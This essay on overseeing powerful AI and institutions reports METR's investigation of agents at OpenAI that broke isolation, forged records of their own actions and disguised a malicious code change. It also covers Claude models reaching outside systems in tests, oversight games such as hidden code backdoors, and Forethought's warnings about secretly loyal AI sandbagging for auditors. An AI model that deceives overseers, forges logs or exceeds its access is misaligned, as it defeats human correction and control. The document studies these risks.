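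METR could also test whether its records were complete. It drew 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. From this it estimated that the agents in its collection produced well over 95 percent of the activity on the board, although gaps within transcripts reduced the share it could see to a little over 90 percent. Nuclear inspectors looking for undeclared plants have no comparable list to draw from. The method cannot reveal messages that agents sent by other routes. METR found some of these, but thinks they were a small minority.

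The agents could also have tampered with the evidence. OpenAI copied the board on July 20, a day after agents had gained enough control of its systems that they could probably have edited or deleted messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they did, but cannot rule it out. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, agents inserted false records of their own actions. The ones METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but it might have missed a more skillful forgery. Isolation had therefore been protecting the overseer's evidence as well as the outside world, and its failure made that evidence less reliable.

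The quantity of text was a bigger obstacle than forgery. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average were 2 million tokens, the whole set would contain about 2 billion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need 65 working years to read it. AI agents could read it in under seven minutes at the highest rate OpenAI allowed the investigators, 400 million tokens a minute. METR therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol.

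GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, accounting for about 5 percent of the agents. The investigators did not have access to the other, an internal research model. METR did not catch the analysis agents lying, but was not confident it would have. It caught many mistakes, including one in which an agent overlooked a large amount of data and nobody noticed for some time.

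The analysis agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. In one case, an agent in the attack proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless description. The analysis agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When METR had a second analysis agent check, it answered that the first might have *overstated* the problem, because other agents on the board had approved the change. The investigators could correct this case because a person looked at it closely, but the analysis ran to more than a thousand pages, too many to check this way.

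These weaknesses do little to weaken the finding that isolation failed, because thousands of surviving messages establish it, and even a hostile analyst could hardly have invented them all. The weaknesses matter more for what METR reports about the agents' motives or how well the agents cooperated.

OpenAI and METR had agreed on seven questions, which covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the nature of the test had contributed. The questions left out whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances, how training had produced the behavior, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. An overseer deciding whether to let OpenAI resume its tests would need answers to most of the omitted questions.

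METR discloses that it took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing, and that OpenAI could redact anything that was not public. METR also knew that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and it says this affected some of its decisions while drafting and negotiating redactions. It stands by its conclusions and describes OpenAI's staff as very forthcoming. But OpenAI chose to let the investigators in and to invite them back when they asked for more, and METR had no legal way to insist.

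Anthropic had a similar failure and a similar problem with missing records. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests. An outside partner had built the tests, in which Claude was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. Anthropic found three of the incidents by having AI agents search about 141,000 transcripts. The search had missed another set of transcripts, which Anthropic noticed in August while collecting material for METR. That set contained the fourth incident, from January.

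Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged and found the same four serious incidents and no others. This is much better evidence than the first search provided, and Anthropic obtained it partly because preparing records for an outsider had exposed a gap. In at least one case, the isolation had failed for about seven months before anyone knew.

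### A verdict on Anthropic's models

In October, METR reviewed the argument in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims the developer did not intend. No transcript could settle whether this was true. The argument consists of eight claims. One is that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the skills they would need to cause harm unnoticed. Several are about the models' dispositions, for example that they are very unlikely to have a severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has missed. Others are about safeguards, such as the monitoring of what models do inside the company. Anthropic also claims that it has considered enough of the ways in which things could go wrong.

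Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the report's conclusion that the risk was low as of July 2026. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, had no transcripts comparable to those at OpenAI, and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say its feedback changed none of their conclusions.

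Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. But they agreed mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and gave much less weight to the company's safeguards or to how it had trained the models to behave well. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. They also weren't confident that the same methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

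That last doubt makes the agreement much less reassuring, because agreement is useful evidence only if a real problem would have led to disagreement.

The reliance on limited ability also gives the verdict a short life. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a model has a 10 percent chance of being seriously misaligned, that a misaligned model has a 1 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, and that the safeguards would stop half of the attempts. The overall risk is

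0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 0.05 percent.

If the next model is no better aligned or guarded, but has a 50 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk rises to 2.5 percent, fifty times as high. An overseer who had approved the first model because it was weak would have learned very little about the second. If the second model could hide its abilities during tests, repeating the assessment might give the same result.

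Anthropic acknowledges part of this in its report. The limitations it lists include the possibility that models have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes, that they recognize tests more often than it believes, and that abilities or dispositions change suddenly as models grow. So even the claim about ability, the easiest of the eight to test, depends partly on whether the model performs as well as it can during testing.

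The internal report contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Companies can have good reasons to withhold such examples, since describing what a monitor misses would help anyone who wanted to evade it. But outsiders who read only the public version would probably have been too confident in the safeguards, and they couldn't tell by how much. METR itself had to trust Anthropic's account of its own monitoring.

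A broad review can be useful even when it cannot settle the main question. In May, METR (2026) found that the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR then published an updated review covering changes it expected Anthropic to make. A reviewer who cannot inspect the models can still check whether an argument supports its conclusion, which takes less access and probably less expertise.

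METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026 as part of its assessment of research acceleration at Anthropic. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, this time from AI that speeds up AI research. But it thought Anthropic's models might plausibly have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by mid-July.

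An early-warning threshold should give a clear signal when a model crosses it. If an evaluator with extensive access can say only that the models may have crossed it, the threshold is too vague or the quantity is too hard to measure. Anthropic had also revised its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. Revising a threshold may be sensible as understanding improves, but an overseer has to judge whether the company had a good reason to do it.

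Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a more general reason why such reviews end in best guesses. She was one of the investigators at OpenAI but writes here in a personal capacity. Companies do not usually make standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system would try to escape human control. A model may do well on tests of its behavior only because it learned in training to do well on such tests. Cotra worries that people talk of "auditing" and "verifying" before the science can support it.

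Her point explains much of the contrast between the two investigations. Before METR arrived at OpenAI, everyone could agree on what isolation meant and what would count as a breach, so one message from one agent to another was enough to show that isolation had failed. Short of a catastrophe, no comparable observation would prove Anthropic's conclusion wrong, and years without a catastrophe would not prove it right. Another month at Anthropic with every document available might have changed the reviewers' estimate, but it would not have given them proof.

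### Experiments with weaker judges

Researchers have also measured how far an overseer can fall behind before it fails. Engels (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treats oversight as a game between a weaker and a stronger player, and gives each a score on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the gap between them is *D* points, the weaker player's expected chance of winning is

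1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)).

At a gap of 400 points the chance is 1 in 11, or about 9 percent.

General ability differs from skill at oversight, so the model has a separate Elo score for each task. That score rises with general ability, but only between two plateaus. A system on the lower plateau is too weak for a little more ability to help, and a system on the upper plateau already does the task about as well as it ever will. A good tripwire would be a task on which both sides have reached the upper plateau, so that the stronger side's extra ability no longer helps it. Counting the chips in a room may be close to that.

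The experiments used four games between AI systems of different strength. Mafia is a party game in which some players are secretly killers. In Debate, two systems argue for opposite answers before a judge. In Backdoor Code, the overseer has to find a flaw that its opponent has hidden in a program. Wargames simulates a conflict. With a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated rates of successful oversight were 51.7 percent for Debate, 13.5 percent for Mafia, 10.0 percent for Backdoor Code and 9.4 percent for Wargames. The rates fell further when the system being overseen was even stronger.

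The same gap in general ability left the overseer with roughly an even chance in one game and a one-in-ten chance in two others. An overseer in Debate may benefit from arguing for the true answer, which is often easier to defend. The Backdoor Code result is discouraging for narrow checks. Whether a program contains a planted flaw is about as narrow a question as an inspector could ask, and answering it requires no opinion about the programmer's aims. But the stronger side can choose a flaw that the weaker side will not recognize, so a narrow question helps only if the breach is also hard to hide.

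These rates come from a theory of nested oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Adding levels makes each gap smaller, but every level has to succeed. If the two sides are otherwise evenly matched, oversight across a gap of 400 points in a single step has a 9 percent chance of success. Splitting that gap into two gaps of 200 raises the chance at each level to 24 percent, but the chance that both levels succeed is 0.24², or about 6 percent.

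Nesting can help when the game favors the overseer. If the overseer has an advantage worth 300 points, perhaps because it chooses which work to inspect and the opponent doesn't know the choice, a single step across the 400-point gap succeeds 36 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for two levels and 33 percent for four. Adding levels therefore helps only up to a point, and an overseer gains more from increasing its advantage in the game than from adding intermediaries.

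METR's use of GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI was a rough version of such nesting. But the theory assumes that each level has established that the next one is trustworthy, and METR had not established this about the model and had good reason to doubt it.

An outmatched overseer might still hope to get expertise from AI. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could judge proposals for AI safety research. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs for which the researchers reported strong confidence in their comparison. They estimate that human researchers agree with the resulting labels for which proposal was better 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time. With so few pairs, the margin of error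 on that score is about 10 points either way, so it is barely distinguishable from the 50 percent expected from guessing.

The labels record which proposals experts preferred, but nobody knows which would have produced better research. A model that disagreed with the experts might sometimes be right, but an overseer without expertise could not tell when. Under a cap on capabilities research, somebody must decide whether a project counts as useful safety work, and it would therefore be rash to let such a model make that decision.

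Models do much better when an experiment can settle the matter. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave 20 models and 24 human experts eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a fixed AI agent wrote the code. The best human attempt needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing as the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, to reach the same score (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model also cost about a thirtieth as much per attempt.

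This fits the idea that AI can help an overseer most where somebody can score the answer, but the two tests also differ in other ways. In *TASTE* a model compares written proposals once, whereas in *TasteVal* it can run an experiment, learn from the result and try again. The models were also different, as were the experts they were compared with.

Neither these experiments nor METR's two investigations compare a narrow check with a broad judgment under equal conditions. METR had raw records at OpenAI but only a written report at Anthropic, so it may have been more certain about OpenAI as much because of this access as because the question was narrower. A fair comparison would give equally skilled reviewers the same transcripts, some with planted violations, and the same amount of time. Half would judge whether any agent had contacted another, and the other half would judge whether the model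 was safe to keep running.

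## Authority split between bodies: the US surveillance court

Another way to limit a powerful organization without judging its conduct as a whole is to require it to get a second body's consent. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts electronic communications for the United States, needs approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for much of its surveillance. The court's judges know far less about how the NSA's computers work than the agency does. The government has released many of the court's formerly secret papers, so outsiders can follow what happened when the agency broke the terms of the court's approval.

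The court has eleven members, all federal trial judges. One is on duty in Washington each week, with help from staff lawyers. Usually only the government appears before the court, so no opposing lawyer points out mistakes.

### Searching with unapproved numbers

In May 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court began ordering telephone companies to give the NSA a daily copy of their call records. These showed which numbers had called each other, when and for how long, but not what anyone said. In an order of 2 March 2009, the court observed that nearly all the records concerned people whom the FBI was not investigating (Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, 2009). That would ordinarily have been reason enough to refuse, but the court had agreed because the government swore that it needed the whole collection to trace terrorists' contacts and proposed strict rules for using the records.

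The most important of these rules let analysts search the records only with a phone number for which the NSA had "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to certain terrorist groups. The agency had to be able to state facts that supported the suspicion, and it could not rely solely on an American's constitutionally protected speech.

Under the rule, someone at the NSA had to judge whether the facts about a number were suspicious enough to approve it. After that, the number was either approved or not, so anyone who could see the searches and the list of approved numbers could recognize a breach without knowing anything about terrorism.

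The NSA also kept an "alert list" of numbers that interested its counterterrorism analysts. Every day its computers compared this list with the incoming call records and reported any matches. On 15 January 2009 the list contained 17,835 numbers, and only 1,935 of them (about 11 percent) met the standard. Each comparison used the call records, so the agency had been breaking the rule daily since the program began, almost 32 months earlier.

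The court learned of this from the government. The U.S. government (2009) wrote in a memorandum that Justice Department lawyers had attended a briefing at the NSA on 9 January, where the alert list came up. The lawyers notified the court six days later.

A very small check would have found the breach sooner. If a clerk with no technical training had drawn three numbers at random from the list as it stood in January 2009 and asked the NSA to show its approval of each, the chance that all three had been approved would have been 0.108³, or about 1 in 800. But the court had no access to the list, and it had no reason to ask for access because the NSA's reports described the list wrongly.

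In August 2006 the agency had told the court that the list held 3,980 numbers and that every foreign number on it met the standard. It repeated much the same description in every later report. The NSA lawyer who drafted the original had asked colleagues to make sure everything in it was "absolutely true", but nobody corrected it. The agency later explained that its lawyers and technical staff had understood the same words differently, and that no single person had a complete technical understanding of the system.

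The NSA also said that some of its staff had thought the rule covered only "archived" data, not newly arrived records. The court said this interpretation "strains credulity". The agency decided when to archive a record, so on that reading it could have avoided the rule by waiting. This was a serious weakness in an otherwise precise rule, because the agency bound by it controlled what "archived" meant in practice.

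### What the court did about it

The NSA also made unapproved searches outside the alert list. Over five days in April 2008, 31 analysts searched the records with 2,373 unapproved foreign numbers, without realizing which database they were using. The NSA retrained them and changed its software so that analysts had to switch on access deliberately. One analyst never installed the new version and made more unapproved searches. Two others used 280 unapproved numbers between December 2008 and January 2009, although the new software and the training were in place. In February 2009, a review ordered by the agency's director found another automated tool that had been making unapproved searches since May 2006.

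The court concluded that the NSA had broken the rules so often that this part of the program "has never functioned effectively". It also found that nobody inside or outside the agency could say with enough certainty whether it was complying. This is worse than the usual problem in nuclear inspections, where a government hiding a plant at least knows that the plant exists.

From March 2009 the NSA had to ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to search each number, a decision the court had previously left to the agency. In an emergency that threatened someone's life, the NSA could search first but had to tell the court by five o'clock on the next business day. The court's order renewing the program that month also required the agency to log each analyst's searches automatically and to have its lawyers check samples of the incoming records at least twice every 90 days.

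This is good evidence for narrow rules. Once the facts came out, the government conceded the breach, and the court tightened the terms without needing to determine anyone's motives. If the rule had only told the NSA to search responsibly, the agency could have argued for months about whether using the alert list was responsible.

But the court also had to judge whether it could trust the NSA as a whole, which it could not do by counting approved numbers. It wrote that it "must rely heavily on the government" to monitor a program of this size, and that it could approve the program only if it had every confidence that officials were doing their utmost to comply. It no longer had that confidence, so it barred normal access until the government regained its trust.

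The court also could not easily decide whether the program was worth keeping. The government reported that the NSA had sent the FBI 275 reports naming 2,549 phone numbers, and it cited three new preliminary investigations. The court wrote that merely opening such an investigation did not seem very significant, and asked for a fuller justification. It still let the NSA keep collecting the records, partly because the government repeatedly said they were vital to national security. An overseer that must rely on the organization it oversees to estimate the benefits will find it hard to order a complete stop.

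### Two more misstatements

The court had approved the collection of individual internet messages to, from or about foreign targets. In May 2011 the government told the judges in another letter that the NSA was in fact collecting whole "transactions", bundles of data that could contain many messages, some of them unconnected with any target. It had been doing so since before the court first approved the program in 2008.

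In its opinion of 3 October 2011, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court complained that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had disclosed "a substantial misrepresentation" about the scope of a major collection program. One earlier case involved the phone records, and the other involved internet metadata, such as addressing information. Almost every record the NSA had gathered in the internet program since 2004 included something the court had not authorized, and the agency noticed only after a full review in August 2009.

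In 2011 the court put several rounds of questions to the government, which had NSA staff examine by hand a representative sample of six months of intercepted traffic. The court then ruled that the agency's rules for handling the bundled messages violated both the surveillance statute and the Constitution. According to Lawfare, the judge credited the government for disclosing the error but still called it a misrepresentation. The statute nevertheless allowed the NSA to keep collecting throughout the five months between the letter and the ruling.

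The court is designed to depend on such disclosures. Walton (2013), then its presiding judge, told the Senate that the government must notify the court in writing as soon as it discovers a breach, and say what it will do about it. The judges can then ask questions, hold hearings, order remedies and, less often, order the government to stop. A few weeks later, in a statement to the Washington Post quoted by the digital rights group EFF (2013), he wrote that the court "does not have the capacity to investigate issues of noncompliance".

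EFF goes too far in treating this as an admission that the court cannot do the oversight officials claim it does, because the court imposed real restrictions in 2009 and 2011. In testimony published by the law firm Alston & Bird, Peter Swire describes the government's reporting of breaches as timely and reliable. The record partly supports him, since the Justice Department reported the alert list only six days after the briefing. But the government can report a breach only after somebody notices it, and in the phone-records case that took 32 months.

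Other institutions could in principle make up for the court's lack of investigators. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose five members the Senate confirms for six-year terms, reviews counterterrorism programs and advises Congress and the president. According to Midpage's *Travis LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties* (2025), two members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, received emails in January 2025 asking them to resign, and then lost their posts without stated cause. With another Democrat gone, only one member, a Republican, remained. The Record reports that without a quorum the board could not open or close projects, although its staff could continue work that members had already approved.

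Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that Walton, the judge who had written the 2009 order, ruled in May 2025 that the dismissals were illegal. The government appealed. In July the D.C. Circuit (2025) reasoned that the public suffers when a court wrongly shields a president's appointees from his control, and observed that the loss of a quorum had not persuaded the Supreme Court in similar cases. The dispute was still unresolved in November 2026, when James (2026) urged the court to protect the board's independence in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. So for much of this period the president had been able to stop the board from starting new inquiries, even though it was supposed to watch his agencies, and Madison had the same worry about branches of government that depend on one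 another.

### Why several checks may amount to one

The NSA had no great advantage in intelligence over the judges, who understood the alert list once somebody described it accurately. Rost (2026) asks what happens to such arrangements when the gap in ability is much larger, in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*.

Rost imagines that people give authority over a limited field, such as checking compliance with treaties, to an AI system far more capable than any human institution. They keep the formal power to override it or shut it down. He then applies six tests from political theory and AI safety: whether the system's authority is legitimate, whether people can hold it to account, whether they can correct it, whether they can contest its decisions so that it does not dominate them, whether it stays within its assigned scope, and whether the rest of government would survive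 its failure.

He argues that existing institutions can fail on one count without failing on the others. If a central bank explains its reasoning badly, legislators can still question its governors, compare inflation with the target, and appoint someone else. Each of these checks gives some protection if another fails.

Rost expects legitimacy, accountability and protection from domination to fail together if the gap is large enough, because all three depend on people's ability to evaluate the system independently. People need that ability to understand the system's reasons before accepting its authority, to judge its performance when holding it to account, and to recognize that something is wrong with a decision so they can contest it. Rost thinks the other tests fail for separate reasons. A very capable system may be able to resist correction, people are tempted to give it more work when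 it succeeds, and a single system is a single point of failure.

The effect on detection is easy to calculate. Suppose three bodies each notice half of all breaches. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them notices a given breach is

1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, or 87.5 percent.

If all three bodies miss the same breaches, the chance of catching a breach is 50 percent, and adding more bodies that miss the same ones would not raise it. Real cases probably lie between this and full independence. If the three bodies' results always match on half of the breaches and are independent on the rest, they will catch about 69 percent overall.

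Whether oversight bodies fail independently or together can decide whether they deter anyone. In the inspection game, if the gain from an undetected breach is three times the loss from exposure, cheating stops being worthwhile only once the chance of exposure exceeds 75 percent. Three bodies are enough to deter cheating in this case if they fail independently, but not if they fail together.

More vetoes can also block more honest requests. If each of the three bodies wrongly refuses one honest request in ten, and their errors are independent, together they will block 27 percent of honest requests. Bodies that always agree would block only 10 percent. An organization under oversight may therefore find like-minded overseers much more convenient, and it can honestly call them more efficient.

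The surveillance court's experience suggests that Rost's starting point is a little too optimistic. The NSA's lawyers, the Justice Department and the court all reviewed the phone-records program, yet none of them noticed the problem with the alert list for more than two and a half years. They missed it because they relied on the same wrong description, not because the subject was beyond them. So several checks that share a source of information can amount to one, even when the gap in ability is modest. Letting one of the bodies inspect the system directly would then help a great deal, but much less if nobody in that body could understand what they saw.

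Rost's argument is also conceptual, and one might object that he built the conclusion into it. He takes his tests from democratic theories that require people to understand and contest power, then applies them to a system he defines as beyond human understanding. He replies that not everything fails, since central banks largely pass the accountability test, while the use of a secret algorithm in criminal sentencing partly fails the legitimacy test. He also asks whether the imagined system fails because of a fault in the system or in the theory, which may have tacitly assumed that rulers and ruled have similar minds.

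These answers deal with the charge that Rost rigged the tests, but a smaller circularity remains. He calls a gap "radical" when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough for the usual checks to work, so those checks fail under a radical gap almost by definition. It is still unclear when a real organization would reach that point, and which checks need so little understanding of the system that they would still work. His imagined ruler is also a single AI system, whereas an international project would still have human directors, whom people could question, replace or prosecute.

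### Keeping a mandate narrow

Rost is more hopeful about limits on scope, which he sees as a problem that better institutional design might solve. He identifies three ways a capable authority's scope tends to grow. Legislatures may give it more tasks because it did well at the last one. It may exceed its mandate in a crisis and get approval afterwards. Or its boundaries may be vague enough for it to connect its own field to almost anything else. His remedies are, respectively, constitutional rules that are hard to change, crisis procedures agreed on beforehand, and an independent body to settle disputes about boundaries.

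The European Union already has a procedure of this kind, and it shows that a tripwire's usefulness depends heavily on what it triggers. National parliaments can object that a draft EU law deals with something better left to member states. Objections representing a third of the parliaments' votes within eight weeks trigger a "yellow card". Counting the votes takes no expertise, but the European Commission, which proposed the law, only has to review it and may keep it unchanged.

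In 2012, objections from twelve parliaments passed the threshold for the first time, over Monti II, a proposal on the right to strike and other collective action. The Commission withdrew it, citing a lack of support among member governments, but did not accept that it had overstepped. Rost cites research that found the parliaments had used this narrow procedure mostly to object to the policy itself. It worked only because the politics already favored withdrawal. A joint AI project whose members could only trigger a review by its own directors would have much the same weakness.

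### Dividing authority inside an AI project

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, examines how a few people might use AI to seize power. It considers a single centralized project especially dangerous because the project's leaders could gain exclusive access to the most powerful systems, or train them to be secretly loyal to themselves, and the government would have no other supplier of comparable ability. Forethought accepts that centralization could also reduce other risks by slowing the race between developers and improving security, but advises against it unless those risks make it necessary.

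If governments do create such a project, Forethought wants several bodies to oversee it, including legislative committees, courts and ideally allied countries. Senior officials in the project should be able to check one another, so that nobody has too much power to act alone. Different human teams should control different stages of development, even after AI systems can do all the work. More than one person should have to approve access to models without safeguards, and several people should review all the code that goes into a new model.

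One proposal is almost a pure tripwire. Immediately after training, the project would calculate a hash of the model's weights, and people in several places would keep copies of it. If anyone altered the weights later, the hash would change, and any of those people could notice. But the hash doesn't show how the model came to have those weights. If somebody had trained the model to be secretly loyal, every later check would still pass, because the weights would not have changed since the hash was made.

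Other proposals also leave something for outsiders to check and something they cannot see:

| Arrangement | What an outsider can check | What could make it ineffective |
|---|---|---|
| Two officials must approve a training run | Whether both signatures are there, and came before the run | One official signs whatever the other sends |
| Separate teams control each stage | Staff lists and access rights | All the teams rely on the same AI system |
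| Several people review the code | Names, dates and recorded comments | None of them understands the important part |
| Courts and legislators oversee the project | Their legal powers, budgets and membership | They believe the project's account of itself |
| Auditors get the project's best AI | Whether they have working access | The AI does worse work for auditors than for its makers |

Computers can enforce the items in the middle column. A data center could block a large run until it received two valid digital signatures, and an outsider with access to its logs could confirm that no large run had started without them. This protects against a director who acts alone. The signatures are also evidence, so a second official who signed a disastrous order could not easily deny it.

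Deference is much harder to measure, because a careful reviewer whom applicants have learned to satisfy can have the same approval rate as one who reads nothing. The surveillance court approves more than 99 percent of final applications, which critics take as proof that it signs whatever the government sends. Walton replied that the figure leaves out applications that officials changed or dropped after the court's lawyers raised concerns, and that the court sought more information or altered the terms in a significant share of cases. He added that judges in ordinary criminal cases had refused only 5 of 13,593 wiretap requests between 2008 and 2012.

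Members of a joint project could learn more by planting faulty requests. Suppose testers send the same 40 flawed training plans to two reviewing bodies, and each body catches 20. If their mistakes are independent, they should both miss about 10 of the plans. If they both miss the same 20, the second body has caught nothing that the first missed. Missing more than 10 in common would not prove that the bodies lack independence, since even independent reviewers tend to miss the subtlest faults. Testers can also plant only faults that they understand, and a project much better at AI than the testers could use faults beyond their understanding.

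The most serious problem may be that both bodies rely on the same AI adviser. Overseers who cannot follow the project's work will want AI to help them, and Forethought recommends giving auditors access to the project's AI research capabilities for that reason. But it also warns that a secretly loyal system could deliberately do worse work for anyone except the person it serves. Two reviewing bodies that consulted such a system could make the same mistake even if they had separate staff, budgets and signatures. Forethought would prefer several projects of similar ability, whose systems could monitor one another. That isn't possible when a single project has a large lead, and Forethought expects such a project to know far more than any auditor about how to hide a loyalty.

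An outsider can see some of the conditions that lead to capture, such as who appoints, pays and can dismiss the overseers. Overseers with a legal right to enter and inspect would be in a stronger position than METR, which could look only where companies allowed it. Legal protection still depends on the courts' willingness to enforce it, as the members of the privacy board discovered. Even an overseer with a secure job may come to share the project's outlook simply by working with its staff for years.

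Members can also check in advance what happens if the second body does not act. In 2011 the NSA could keep collecting messages while the court considered whether the collection was legal. The phone records order, by contrast, was due to expire at 5 p.m. on 29 May 2009, so the government had to ask again to continue. Emergency powers also need checking in advance. Notice on the next business day may be soon enough for a search of phone records, but a site with 100,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about seven hours, before that notice was due.

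For an AI project, the safer default is to let no large run start without a current signature from the second body, even if that body has too few members to meet. The project's leaders would then have a reason to want its empty seats filled, but also a reason to want them filled with allies.
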